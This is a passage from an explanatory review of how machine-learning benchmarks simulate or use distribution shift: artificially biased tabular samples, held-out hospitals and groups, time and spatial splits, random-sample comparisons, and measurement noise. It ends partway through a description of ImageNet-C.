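Here $F$ is the set of chosen features and $\beta_j$ is the original coefficient. The weight $w_j$ is $\operatorname{sign}(\beta_j)$ for amplification, $-\operatorname{sign}(\beta_j)$ for reversal and $-\operatorname{sign}(\beta_j)\operatorname{sign}(x_{ij})$ for attenuation. For numerical outcomes, the predicted value replaces $\hat p_i$.

As an invented example, suppose high cholesterol predicts heart disease. The fitted model gives a 90% chance of disease to patients two standard deviations above the average ($x=2$) and a 10% chance to those two below it ($x=-2$). The scores are then:

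| Patient | Amplification | Reversal | Attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol, disease | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| High cholesterol, no disease | −1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Low cholesterol, disease | −1.8 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Low cholesterol, no disease | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

A program ranks all the training cases by this score and takes the top 10%, or a larger share if the experimenter wants a milder bias. It fits a linear model to the selected cases and checks whether the coefficient has moved far enough. If it hasn't, the program adds the next cases in the ranking and checks again, stopping if none are left.

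Sign reversal thus favours patients who defy expectations, as the teaching hospital did in the previous section. The teaching hospital still kept 20% of its ordinary patients, but this program takes everyone above a cutoff and nobody below it. The sample may therefore contain no patients with both high cholesterol and heart disease. Reweighting would then fail even for someone who knew the selection rule.

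In the attenuation column, both groups without the disease rank above both groups with it. The same ordering occurs for any single feature with a positive coefficient and a two-class outcome, because the formula reduces to $(\hat p_i-y_i)\,|x_{ij}|$. If the program follows the published formula, an attenuated sample begins with cases of only one outcome. The damage would then come largely from a severe shortage of the other outcome, and only partly from a weakened relation. This matters for the averages because attenuation produced about two-thirds of the two-class training sets that the benchmark kept for CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees.

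### How much the distorted samples cost

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on the distorted samples: three types of boosted decision trees, a random forest, a small neural network, a linear model, and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tabular data. They compared each with the same kind of model trained on the undistorted half, using the same test cases.

The classification tests used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Training on a distorted sample lowered AUC by 0.18 to 0.24 on average, depending on the method. The tests with numerical outcomes used $R^2$, the share of the variation that a model explains. It fell by 0.35 to 0.45, which is more than half of what the models explained when trained on undistorted data.

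Simple models also lost most of their predictive power. Ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its coefficients small, fell from an $R^2$ of 0.52 to about 0.10. In two-class problems where the program reversed one of the most important features and started from 10% of the cases, logistic regression fell from an AUC of 0.85 to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

Two of the three controls on severity worked as intended. Starting from a smaller share of the cases lowered performance more, and so did distorting a feature that correlates strongly with the outcome. On the 27 datasets where every setting was feasible, distorting the most important features lowered $R^2$ by 0.18 to 0.29 and AUC by 0.07 to 0.11, while distorting the least important lowered them by less than 0.07 and 0.04. The third control, the size of the change in the coefficient, predicted severity poorly. For instance, amplifying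 a coefficient more had no consistent effect in classification.

A likely reason is that changing one coefficient also changes the others. In classification, the coefficients the program was not trying to change typically moved by slightly more than their original size. In regression, the median change was between 26% and 61%, depending on the distortion. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues take this as evidence that the shifts are realistic, because they affect the whole structure of the data. It also means that nobody can attribute a loss to the one relation the experimenter chose to distort.

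### What the averages mean

The averages overstate the usual drop in score from a biased sample, because the benchmark excludes every training set that lowered the score by less than 0.1. For example, if five training sets lowered it by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.15 and 0.20, the average drop would be 0.08, but the two that pass the filter would average 0.175. The benchmark also excludes the worst failures, those with a score below −1, which $R^2$ can reach when predictions are terrible.

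The severity analysis gives some idea of how much the filter affects the results. Some of its averages are below 0.1, so it must include training sets that the filter would have removed. Even at the harshest setting for sample size, performance fell by an average of 0.08 to 0.12 AUC and 0.09 to 0.23 $R^2$, about half the headline figures or less. The comparison is rough because this analysis covers fewer datasets and leaves out the neural network and logistic regression, which sometimes failed catastrophically.

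The filter also makes it hard to compare methods. It seems to work separately for each one, since the detailed results for two-class problems list 300 retained training sets for CatBoost and about 540 for the small neural network. This suggests the neural network suffers serious damage much more often, but averaging over each method's own failures hides the difference.

The figure of about 15,500 training sets probably counts pairs of a training set and a method, because for classification these counts add up across six methods to almost exactly the 6,489 "shifts" reported. The number of distinct training sets would then be several times smaller. The 200 datasets are also not fully independent. Abalone, Red Wine and Concrete Compressive Strength each appear once as a regression problem and once as a classification problem, and three entries are named Bank Personal Loan.

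The comparison models had more training data as well as better data. They used the whole training half, while a distorted sample could be a tenth of that size. In a dataset of 1,000 rows, that means 500 cases against as few as 50. Let $A(N)$ be the score after training on all $N$ representative cases, $A(n)$ the score after training on a random sample of $n$ of them, and $B(n)$ the score after training on a distorted sample of $n$. The reported loss is then

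$$A(N)-B(n)=\big[A(N)-A(n)\big]+\big[A(n)-B(n)\big].$$

Only the second bracket measures bias. The first is the ordinary effect of having less data, which the benchmark does not measure. Measuring it would take only one more model, trained on a random sample of the same size. Without that model, nobody can tell how much of the extra damage from smaller starting samples is due to bias.

Sample size does not explain all of the harm, because some distorted samples started with 90% of the available cases. In 18 such sets, which attenuated an important feature in a regression problem, CatBoost's average $R^2$ fell from 0.90 to 0.35. Losing a random tenth of the data would hardly be noticeable. Because these 18 sets had passed the filter, they show how much harm a nearly complete sample can do, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

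### Finding the distortion with a language model

Since nothing in the sample identifies the bias, correcting it requires outside knowledge. For example, someone who knows medicine would distrust a table in which smoking appears to protect against lung cancer. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tested whether a language model has this kind of knowledge. They showed Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, the coefficients from a distorted sample and asked it to name the most suspicious features. They then compared its list with the features whose coefficients had changed most.

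Their measure was Recall@5, the share of the five most changed features that appear among the model's top five. Over 300 distorted samples it averaged 37.4%, or about 1.9 of the five features, against 16.8%, or 0.8 features, for random choice. Recall was highest for amplification (42.7%), followed by sign reversal (36.7%) and attenuation (32.7%).

This is better than chance, but random choice is a weak baseline. The features with the largest changes probably also tend to have large coefficients in the distorted sample, particularly after amplification, so a rule that picked the five largest coefficients might beat chance without any knowledge of the subject. Amplification was also easier to spot than reversal, which is a little suspicious because a coefficient with the wrong sign should be the most obvious error to anyone who knows the field.

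Many of the tables are also famous. *Titanic* passenger records and Boston house prices appear in many tutorials, so a language model may remember them, which it could not do with a hospital's private records. The experiment also stopped at finding suspicious coefficients. It did not correct them and check whether predictions improved, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. A stronger model might well do better at both finding and correcting them.

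### Varying one thing at a time

INCONVENIENT changes the size of the sample, the mix of outcomes and several relations at once. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, kept such changes apart. They described each image by two attributes, the label to predict and a nuisance attribute that should not matter. In one dataset of simple drawings, the label is a shape and the nuisance attribute is its colour. They intended every combination to be equally common in the test images, and distorted the training images in three ways:

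- For a spurious correlation, they gave each shape its own colour and then added a small number $N$ of images in which shape and colour are unrelated.
- For rare values, they included only $N$ images of one colour, such as blue, and all the images of the others.
- For unseen values, they left that colour out altogether.

Under the spurious correlation, $N$ has to be at least 1 because the few exceptions make the task well defined. Without them, every heart is red and every red object is a heart, so the training images cannot show whether the task is to recognise hearts or to recognise red.

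In one experiment they gave some training images wrong labels. In another they reduced the total number of images but kept the share of rare ones constant. The second experiment isolates the effect of dataset size, which INCONVENIENT does not separate from the effect of bias.

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models, covering 19 methods and six datasets, and no method was always best. Under spurious correlation, the most reliable method used a second network to redraw each training image with a different nuisance attribute, such as by turning a red heart blue. When some attribute values were rare, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, helped more. That advantage came mostly from the four datasets of simple objects and often disappeared on the two realistic datasets, of tissue slides and wildlife photographs.

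The amount of training data also affected the ranking of methods, so the best method for a large biased sample may not be the best for a small one. Hand-designed alterations to the training images, such as crops and colour changes, generally helped when there was plenty of data but did poorly when there was little. Wrong labels changed the ranking much less.

The result can also depend on which attribute the model must predict. When Wiles and colleagues swapped the roles of shape and colour in the drawings, so that models had to name the colour of an unseen shape, every method was nearly perfect. Naming the shape of an object in an unseen colour was harder. A claim that a model is robust to unseen values therefore applies only to the particular pair of attributes tested.

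Keeping the target fixed is also hard with the realistic datasets. For the tissue slides, the label is the presence of a tumour and the nuisance attribute is the hospital. To create a spurious correlation, the experimenters trained on tumour images from two hospitals and healthy images from three others, then tested on a mixture from all five. For unseen attribute values, they used the existing WILDS split, which tests only on hospitals missing from training. Harder slides may account for part of the drop in that test.

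### When the test cases change too

*ControlledShifts* does not use a fixed target. It tests models that predict where vehicles will go next, using about 45,000 driving scenarios from Waymo. For each of three splits, it measures one characteristic of the scenarios and holds out those at one end of the scale for testing. The first split holds out the 15% with the most bystanders, meaning road users that don't affect the car's decisions, and then deletes those bystanders from the test scenarios, which ideally would not change the predictions. The second holds out the 15% with the highest score for safety relevance. The third groups scenarios by road layout and holds out the most distinctive groups, which are mostly long, straight roads.

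A uniform random split is the control. The table shows how much each model's error in predicting the final position rises from familiar scenes to held-out ones. The basic model uses only the car's own path, while the four full models also use the map and data on other road users.

| Split | Basic model | Four full models |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +1% | −1% to +1% |
| Bystanders | +12% | +21% to +27% |
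| Safety relevance | +3% | +8% to +21% |
| Road layout | −5% | +8% to +37% |

The basic model helps to separate the causes. Its input doesn't include bystanders, so deleting them cannot affect it, but its error still rises by 12% in that split, so some of the full models' added error there probably comes from the scenes. On the held-out roads, the basic model does slightly better than before and the full models do worse. Those roads don't seem to be harder, so the full models have probably learned something about road layouts that doesn't carry over to new ones.

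The size of a drop in performance also depends on the measure. On the safety-relevant scenes, the error in final position rose by an average of 11%, but predicted paths came too close to another road user 26% more often.

*ControlledShifts* trains each model only once per split and treats all the differences as effects of the shift, but its own results suggest that chance plays a large part. In the road-layout split, the basic model's average error is 8.0 metres on familiar scenes and 7.7 on held-out ones. Together these scenes make up the whole collection, so the model's overall average is about 8 metres. The same kind of model trained on the random split averages 10.6 metres over the same collection. Training on a narrower range of roads is unlikely to have cut the error by a quarter, so much of this difference probably comes from chance in training.

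That undermines the "stability" score, one of the benchmark's two summary scores. The other, "quality", compares a model with the basic model on the same scenes. Stability compares a model's errors under a shift with the errors of the same kind of model under the random split, so the two sets of errors come from different test scenes and separate training runs. The basic model gets a stability score of 1.19 on road layout, as if the shift had improved it. Comparisons between familiar and held-out scenes within a single run are more trustworthy, because both use the same trained model. To measure how much the training sample itself harms performance, the experimenter would still need a reference model trained on scenes like the held-out ones.

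### The missing comparison with real samples

With a fixed target and a size-matched control, a constructed test can establish that a particular distortion of the sample caused a particular loss. To say what biased samples cost in practice, one also needs to know how common each distortion is. If distortion $k$ occurs with probability $q_k$ and costs $\Delta_k$, the expected cost is

$$\sum_k q_k\,\Delta_k.$$

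INCONVENIENT estimates $\Delta_k$, mostly for harmful distortions, but not $q_k$. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues mention one dataset of head-and-neck cancer patients in which the effect of marijuana use has the opposite sign from its effect in the population, so reversals do occur in real samples. But they don't compare any real convenience sample with their artificial ones.

Such a comparison is possible wherever a complete record exists alongside a partial one. A national cancer registry, for example, includes each hospital's patients along with all the others. A researcher could fit the same linear model to the registry and to each hospital's share of it, and count how many coefficients shrink, grow or change sign. Training one model on each hospital's records and another on an equally large random sample from the registry would then show how much real biased samples reduce performance. I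 suspect most hospitals would produce many small distortions and few reversals, because hospitals don't choose patients by their influence on a regression coefficient.

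## Tests that use shifts found in existing data

Most large datasets pool records from several hospitals, regions or years, so an experimenter can use an existing distribution shift instead of inventing one. The experimenter can exclude one hospital, called the held-out domain, from training and test the model on it. Testers of language models hold out whole datasets of prompts in the same way. A difference between two real hospitals has actually occurred, whereas a shift created by reversing a coefficient in a program may never have. But the test cases now change along with the training cases, so a low score may only mean that the new hospital's cases are harder.

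### Holding out a hospital

Koh and colleagues made this design standard in 2021 with WILDS. Its best-known dataset, Camelyon17, consists of small images cut from tissue slides from five hospitals. Wiles and colleagues also used these slides to test tumour detection. Koh and colleagues train on 30 slides from three hospitals, tune on the fourth hospital and test on the fifth. They made tumours equally common in the images from every hospital, so a difference in tumour frequency can't explain a drop in performance.

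Accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The figure for the fourth is slightly inflated because the model was tuned there. Accuracy therefore appears to fall by 8 or 23 points at a new hospital, depending on the hospital. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth for testing because its images looked the most distinctive. Accuracy there also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten runs that differed only in their random starting point.

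The 93.2% baseline is also generous, because those images come from the same 30 slides as the training images. Some of the drop may be due to testing on new slides rather than at a new hospital.

A September 2026 rerun in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) had similar results, with 96.6% on familiar slides, 78.7% at the fourth hospital and 67.3% at the fifth. The rerun used only the training hospitals to tune the model, so neither new hospital influenced it.

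### Is the target harder?

To learn how much of the drop in accuracy at the fifth hospital came from harder images and how much from a lack of suitable training data, Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so at least half of the original drop came from the lack of suitable training data. The true share could be larger, since one slide is a very small sample of a hospital.

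The target can also be easier than the source. Another WILDS dataset, RxRx1, has microscope images of cells that received one of 1,139 genetic treatments, and holds out whole experimental batches. Accuracy was 35.9% on familiar batches and 29.9% on new ones, an apparent cost of 6 points. Koh and colleagues then replaced some of the training images with images from the new batches, and accuracy there reached 39.8%. So the cost was nearer 10 points, and a slightly easier mix of cell types in the new batches had hidden part of it. (Both of the higher figures probably flatter the model, because it had trained on a second image of the same well of cells.)

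*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a full reference model, trained on the target domain itself, for every target. The benchmark has 95 tasks in action recognition, sentiment analysis and motor fault diagnosis, each tested on a domain held out of training, and it required training 7,402 networks. The table compares ordinary training on the other domains with training on the target for five of the targets.

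| Held-out target | Trained elsewhere | Trained on the target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen 1 | 57.5% | 60.2% | 2.8 |
| Kitchen 2 | 61.2% | 76.1% | 14.9 |
| Kitchen 3 | 60.7% | 76.8% | 16.1 |
| Cartoon figures | 53.4% | 88.5% | 35.1 |
| Motor, operating condition 1 | 42.3% | 99.8% | 57.6 |

The shift lowers scores by about 15 points in two of the kitchens but hardly at all in the first, which is hard even for a model trained there. Without the third column, all three kitchens would look about equally affected. The reference scores are only a rough upper limit, since a model trained on both the target and the other domains might do better.

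Dong and colleagues also found that methods designed for unseen domains mostly gave small gains over ordinary training, and that no method was consistently best. The gain was larger for fault diagnosis, where the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training scored 69.9%. Koh and colleagues had reported a similar result in WILDS five years earlier. All three specialised methods they tried on Camelyon17 scored below ordinary training.

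In their slides *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, David, Kundaje and colleagues mention two datasets they left out of WILDS. One was a driving dataset on which the change from day to night caused no substantial drop in performance, provided the training set was diverse enough. The other covered police stops, and models' predictions of weapon possession had large racial disparities, which they attribute to biased data rather than to the shift.

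### Holding out people

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tabular data. Some tasks hold out places for testing, such as unfamiliar schools or the southern United States, and others hold out groups that studies tend to miss. The diabetes task trains models on white non-Hispanic respondents to a telephone survey and tests them on all other respondents, because health studies have long recruited too many white participants. The health-insurance task trains models on people without disabilities and tests them on people with disabilities, because a disability can make a survey harder to answer.

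These tasks resemble a convenience sample more closely than testing at a new hospital does. They are also harsher, because most convenience samples contain a few members of the neglected group.

The loss in accuracy varies widely between tasks. Gardner and colleagues tuned boosted decision trees, a strong standard method, on source data and compared their accuracy on the source domain and the held-out domain. Accuracy fell by 34.5 percentage points when the model had to predict whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly. It fell by 14.5 points for health insurance, 4.5 for diabetes and only 1.3 for predicting incomes in New England. As in WILDS, tasks were included only if they showed a drop, and here the drop had to be statistically significant.

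Much of the variation in the drops is associated with changes in how common the outcomes are. The four tasks with the biggest changes also have the biggest drops, and the correlation across tasks and models is about 0.7. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the drops and their measures of covariate or concept shift, though WhyShift, another tabular benchmark from 2023, found that changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ were the most common kind of shift in its data.

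Accuracy is a poor measure when outcomes change in frequency. Suppose a model has learned nothing about pupils and predicts that every answer will be correct. Its accuracy will still drop 35 points, from 80% in schools where pupils get 80% of questions right to 45% in schools where they get 45% right.

A July 2026 follow-up gives some support to this reading. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine pretrained tabular models on three of the TableShift tasks. They measured AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks positive cases against negative ones, so pure label shift doesn't change it. One task was to predict who repays a home-equity loan, where the boosted trees had lost 22.6 points of accuracy. The largest AUC drop they report for any task is 0.060. The two studies used different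 models, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the ranking of borrowers seems to have worsened much less than the accuracy figure suggests.

The type of pretraining data made little difference to the size of the drop. Models that scored higher on the source data also tended to score higher on the target data.

### Time splits

Holding out a hospital tests how well a model works at new hospitals in general, while some splits try to imitate one particular future use. In drug discovery, chemists want predictions for compounds that nobody has made yet. They tend to make many close variants of a promising molecule, so a random split puts some variants in training and others in the test set. The model can then score well by matching each test molecule to a near copy in the training set, which is why *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) calls random test sets optimistic.

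One remedy is a scaffold split, which groups molecules by their core structure and holds out whole groups. Another is a time split, which trains on older compounds and tests on newer ones. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) points out that a time split also keeps later discoveries, such as the toxicity of a chemical group, out of training.

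Sheridan (2013), in *Time-Split Cross-Validation as a Method for Estimating the Goodness of Prospective Prediction*, compared the accuracy estimated from different data splits with the accuracy of real predictions for later compounds. Time splits gave the closest estimates, while random splits were too optimistic and holding out whole classes of molecule was too pessimistic. This is rare direct evidence that a test can predict later performance, though it covers only one field and the models of that period.

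The strictest split is not always the best one. The 2025 review *Machine learning for RNA-targeting drug design* says that splitting data by similarity can make a test harder than real use if the model will mostly be applied to molecules from families in its training data.

*Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (May 2026) gives an idea of how much a time split can matter. It includes models that predict when a child can switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The time split tests on the most recent 20% of patients.

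| Model | AUC, random split | AUC, time split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.847 | 0.780 |
| LSTM (a recurrent neural network) | 0.838 | 0.743 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.797 | 0.756 |

Logistic regression performs best under both the random split and the time split. The neural network clearly outperforms the boosted trees under the random split but does slightly worse than them under the time split, so a hospital choosing between those two models would pick differently depending on the split.

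*A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) likewise reports that rankings of methods become less stable under time splits. Its evidence is weaker, because it compares scaffold splits on one collection of datasets with time splits on another, so the data change along with the split. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* avoids this problem when it tests its own stricter split, which holds out structurally unusual molecules. It compares that split with a control that divides the same units in the same proportions and differs only in which units it holds out.

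A time split can also introduce bias. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a dataset of only finished trials. Sorting them by start date fills the test set with short trials, because long trials that began at the same time are still running, so a recent trial's chance of selection depends on its length. The researchers sorted the trials by completion date instead, which reduced the imbalance.

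### Are spatial splits too pessimistic?

Map-makers face a similar problem when they measure something at scattered sites, such as the mass of wood in a forest, and train a model to fill in the rest of the map from satellite images and climate data. Nearby sites resemble each other, and in ordinary cross-validation, which holds out random sites in turn, most test sites have a close neighbour in the training set. To test the model farther from its training data, spatial cross-validation holds out whole blocks of land or removes the training sites around each test site.

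The choice can change whether a model appears to work. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, used an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. Ordinary validation suggested that their model explained more than half of the variation in forest biomass, but under spatial validation it explained almost none. They concluded that the model had hardly any predictive power away from its data, and that ordinary validation had hidden this.

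Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that a map's accuracy is an average over every place on the map, many of which are close to a measured site. They argue that a test that removes all close neighbours makes the model predict far from measured sites, which the map seldom requires. In their experiment on biomass maps, spatial cross-validation was more biased than ordinary cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation also failed when the measured sites were strongly clustered, though less badly. They recommend testing on a random sample of locations, which gives an unbiased estimate however similar neighbouring places are.

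The two sides partly answer different questions. Suppose a model's typical error is 10 tonnes per hectare when the nearest training site is 2 km away, 16 at 15 km and 24 at 60 km. Random folds might test the model on sites about 2 km from the nearest training site, and blocks on sites about 60 km away. If most of the map lies about 15 km from a measured site, random folds underestimate the error and blocks overestimate it. For a region with no measured sites, the blocked test could be about right.

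Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022) turned this into a procedure in *Nearest neighbour distance matching Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for map validation*. Let $G_{\text{map}}(r)$ be the share of places on the map that have a training site within distance $r$, and let $G_{\text{test}}(r)$ be the same share for the test sites during validation. The procedure holds out one site at a time and removes some of its neighbours from training until

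$$G_{\text{test}}(r)\approx G_{\text{map}}(r)$$

over the distances at which sites still resemble each other. If the training sites already cover the map evenly, it removes almost nothing and the result is ordinary cross-validation. In simulations it gave reliable estimates across the sampling patterns tested, while the ordinary and the spatial method each worked only for some.

This method seems the best option when a random sample of locations is unaffordable, but it matches only distance. A mountain 15 km from the nearest site may be much less like that site than a field at the same distance. Wadoux and colleagues' random sample doesn't assume that places at the same distance are equally similar, so it remains the better option for anyone who can pay for the fieldwork.

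### Biased records with a random test sample

A few datasets contain both training records biased by past choices and a random sample. These are the closest real counterparts of the protocol, because the selection is genuine and the random sample represents the target population.

The standard example is Yahoo! R3, a set of song ratings from Yahoo's music service. The training data are more than 300,000 ratings that users chose to give. For the test data, 5,400 users each rated ten songs that Yahoo picked at random. People mostly rate songs they expect to like, so low ratings are much scarcer in the training data. Selection therefore depends on the outcome, as it did at the teaching hospital.

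Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, corrected this bias by estimating how likely a rating of each value is to appear in the records. With $y$ for the rating and $s=1$ for a rating that a user chose to give, Bayes' rule says

$$P(s=1\mid y)=\frac{P(y\mid s=1)\,P(s=1)}{P(y)}.$$

The records supply every term on the right-hand side except $P(y)$, the frequency of each rating among all possible pairs of user and song. Schnabel and colleagues estimated $P(y)$ from 5% of the random ratings and kept the other 95% for testing. They then weighted each training rating by the inverse of its chance of appearing. On a five-point scale, the mean squared error fell from 1.89 to 0.99.

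That gain is much larger than those in the earlier reweighting experiments on housing data, but the correction needed a small random sample in addition to the one used for the test. The random sample is also imperfect, because Yahoo picked the songs at random but not the people, who had agreed to take part in a survey.

Lending, mentioned earlier as an example of selective labels, is the other natural case. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from an online lender that had briefly granted loans regardless of its scoring model. The data included 39,579 ordinary accepted loans, 18,047 rejected applications with no outcome, and 1,967 loans granted at random. The default rate was 39% among the accepted loans and 66% among the random ones. Adding some rejected applicants to the training data, with guessed outcomes, improved predictions for the random loans.

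The lender's selection of applicants cannot explain all of that difference in default rates. Accepted applicants were about 69% of the ordinary pool, so even if every rejected applicant would have defaulted, the overall rate would be only about 58%. The random loans must differ in some other way, perhaps in when the lender made them. Even with this design, researchers therefore need to check that the random sample and the biased records come from the same population.

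Such data are scarce mainly because they are hard to collect. A lender that accepts applicants at random loses money on many of them, and a hospital can't assign treatments at random just to test a model.

### Held out from what?

All these designs require the tester to know what the model trained on. A hospital kept out of the labelled training set may still have supplied images for an earlier stage of training.

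Access to unlabelled target data before the test can greatly change the result. *Towards Precision Photometric Type Ia Supernova Cosmology with Machine Learning* (2024) is mainly about exploding stars, but it also includes tests on two WILDS datasets. A model trained the ordinary way scored 65.2% at the fifth Camelyon17 hospital. Pretraining on unlabelled tissue images, including images from that hospital, raised the score to 91.4%. The hospital's diagnoses were still held out. This is a fair test for a hospital that can share unlabelled images in advance, but much weaker evidence of how the model would perform at one that can't.

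The same approach hardly helped with photographs from unfamiliar wildlife cameras, so exposure to a domain does not guarantee success in it. The macro F1 score, which weights rare and common species equally, rose from 30.4 to 31.2.

Testers often cannot tell what a model pretrained on web data has already seen. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, learned from about 400 million pairs collected online. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, August 2025) measured the distances between domains in standard image benchmarks and found that domains within a benchmark lie close together. CLIP also scores well on these benchmarks without further training. Son and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data already covered these domains, but their evidence would also fit a model that had learned to recognise objects in any style.

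*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that methods based on CLIP still classified the wildlife photographs and satellite images in WILDS poorly.

In the first of two attempts to get a harder test, Son and colleagues trained CLIP further on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, each scored for its distance from ImageNet. CLIP tended to do worse on the more distant datasets, with a correlation of −0.76. The score combines the distance between images with the unfamiliarity of category names. Taken separately, image distance had a correlation of −0.10 and name unfamiliarity had one of −0.61. So the test seems to measure mainly how well the model handles new categories, which is a different problem from recognising familiar objects at a new hospital or in a new style.

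The second approach was to train CLIP to forget images from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and other pictures, until it could no longer distinguish them from random noise. A control model had the same general training without the forgetting. Accuracy on sketches was 45.5%, against 57.2% for the control. On ImageNet it was 48.8% against 52.0%, so the forgetting also damaged general ability. On quick line drawings accuracy was 0.3%, about what guessing would achieve among DomainNet's 345 categories. A model that had never seen such drawings would probably do better, since it could use what it had learned about shapes from photographs. Making a model forget a domain may therefore be a poor way to simulate a model that was never trained on it.

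*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, February 2026) tests models with about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on whether an object appears in an image. The objects are ordinary but are shown in an odd form or have little to do with the rest of the scene. Lin and colleagues find these cases using several models that match images with text. They label a case hard if all of these models flag it and simple if only some do, and people then check the selection. Lin and colleagues argue that the overlap with the training data of open models is negligible, and they find that closed models lose performance in a similar way.

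For closed models, whose training data are secret, that similarity is indirect evidence at best. The selection also makes failures more likely, because cases that several image-text models get wrong are likely to be hard for others. Like INCONVENIENT, the benchmark can show that such weaknesses exist but not how often they matter.

*AssayBench* (2026) splits data by publication date to test how well language models predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Experiments published before 2021 are used for training, and those published after 2021 for testing. Because a language model may have seen the later papers in pretraining, the benchmark adds 19 experiments published after September 2025. A model whose training data end before then cannot have seen the published results. However, 19 experiments is a small sample, and this safeguard will stop working as developers train new models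 on more recent text.

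## When noise differs between training and use

A held-out hospital can differ from the training hospitals in its instruments and record-keeping as well as in its patients. Even with identical patients, the inputs may be noisier in use, as when a nurse takes one blood-pressure reading instead of averaging several. The software that produces a feature may also change, for instance by filling in a zero where it used to look up a value. Labels can be wrong too, and the effect depends on whether the errors are in the training or test data.

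### Exact measurements in training, noisy ones in use

Suppose an outcome follows $y=x+e$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and $e$ is random variation unrelated to $x$. A linear model trained on plenty of exact values of $x$ learns a slope of 1. In use, the instrument records $x^*=x+u$, where $u$ is unrelated noise that also has variance 1. A model with slope $b$ then has an expected squared error of

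$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-bx^*)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(e)+(1-b)^2+b^2.$$

No model can remove the $\operatorname{Var}(e)$ part of the error. The learned slope of 1 adds 1 to this, while the best slope, 0.5, adds 0.5. The trained model now does no better than one that ignores the measurement and predicts the average for everyone ($b=0$).

The best slope is lower because an extreme reading is usually extreme partly by chance. If $x$ and $u$ are normally distributed, people with a reading of 2 have a true value of 1 on average, so their average outcome is 1. In the training data, the average outcome at that reading was 2. The underlying process, $P(y\mid x)$, has not changed, but the noise looks like concept shift in the records, as the broken table join did.

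| Training data | Data in use | Learned slope | Error beyond Var(e) | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact | Noisy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noisy | Noisy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noisy | Exact | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Noise that is the same in training and in use causes no shift, since the model has already learned to discount it. Switching to better instruments after training causes a shift because it changes the noise. In the last row, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but retraining on exact data would reduce it to zero.

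Importance weighting can't fix the problem in the second row. The readings in use have variance 2 instead of 1, so the weights would favour training cases with extreme values of $x$. But those values are exact, and the mean of $y$ at each one is still $x$, so the weighted fit still has a slope of 1. The weighted loss is also misleading, because its expected value is just $\operatorname{Var}(e)$, which leaves out the error that the noise adds in use.

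Adding noise of variance 1 to the training inputs and refitting the model gives the right slope of 0.5. This requires knowing how large the noise is, which can be estimated from repeated readings of the same people but not from the original records.

Medical measurements often change in this way. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, note that studies often average several blood-pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while busy clinics depart from the protocol. They distinguish random error, systematic error (such as a new brand of glucose monitor that reads high), and differential error, which depends on the outcome. For example, doctors who use a risk model may weigh the patients they are worried about and ask the others for their weight.

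These errors affect a model in different ways. Suppose a model uses one normally distributed measurement that averages one standard deviation higher in patients with the disease than in those without it. By the formula that Luijken and colleagues use, its AUC is 0.76. Random noise as large as the spread within each group lowers the AUC to 0.69. A monitor that reads half a standard deviation too high doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC stays at 0.76, but a patient whose true risk is 20% gets a prediction of 29%. Differential error can raise or lower the AUC. In simulations by Luijken and colleagues, differences in measurement sometimes harmed a model so much that it might no longer be clinically useful.

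Testing a model at another hospital may not reveal how differences in measurement noise will affect it in routine use, since the test may also use research-grade measurements. According to *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, earlier work had quantified the effect of such differences in validation studies but had not examined the move from validation to routine use.

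### Damaging images on purpose

With images, an experimenter can apply the noise directly to labelled test data. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this to the validation images of ImageNet. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 kinds of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
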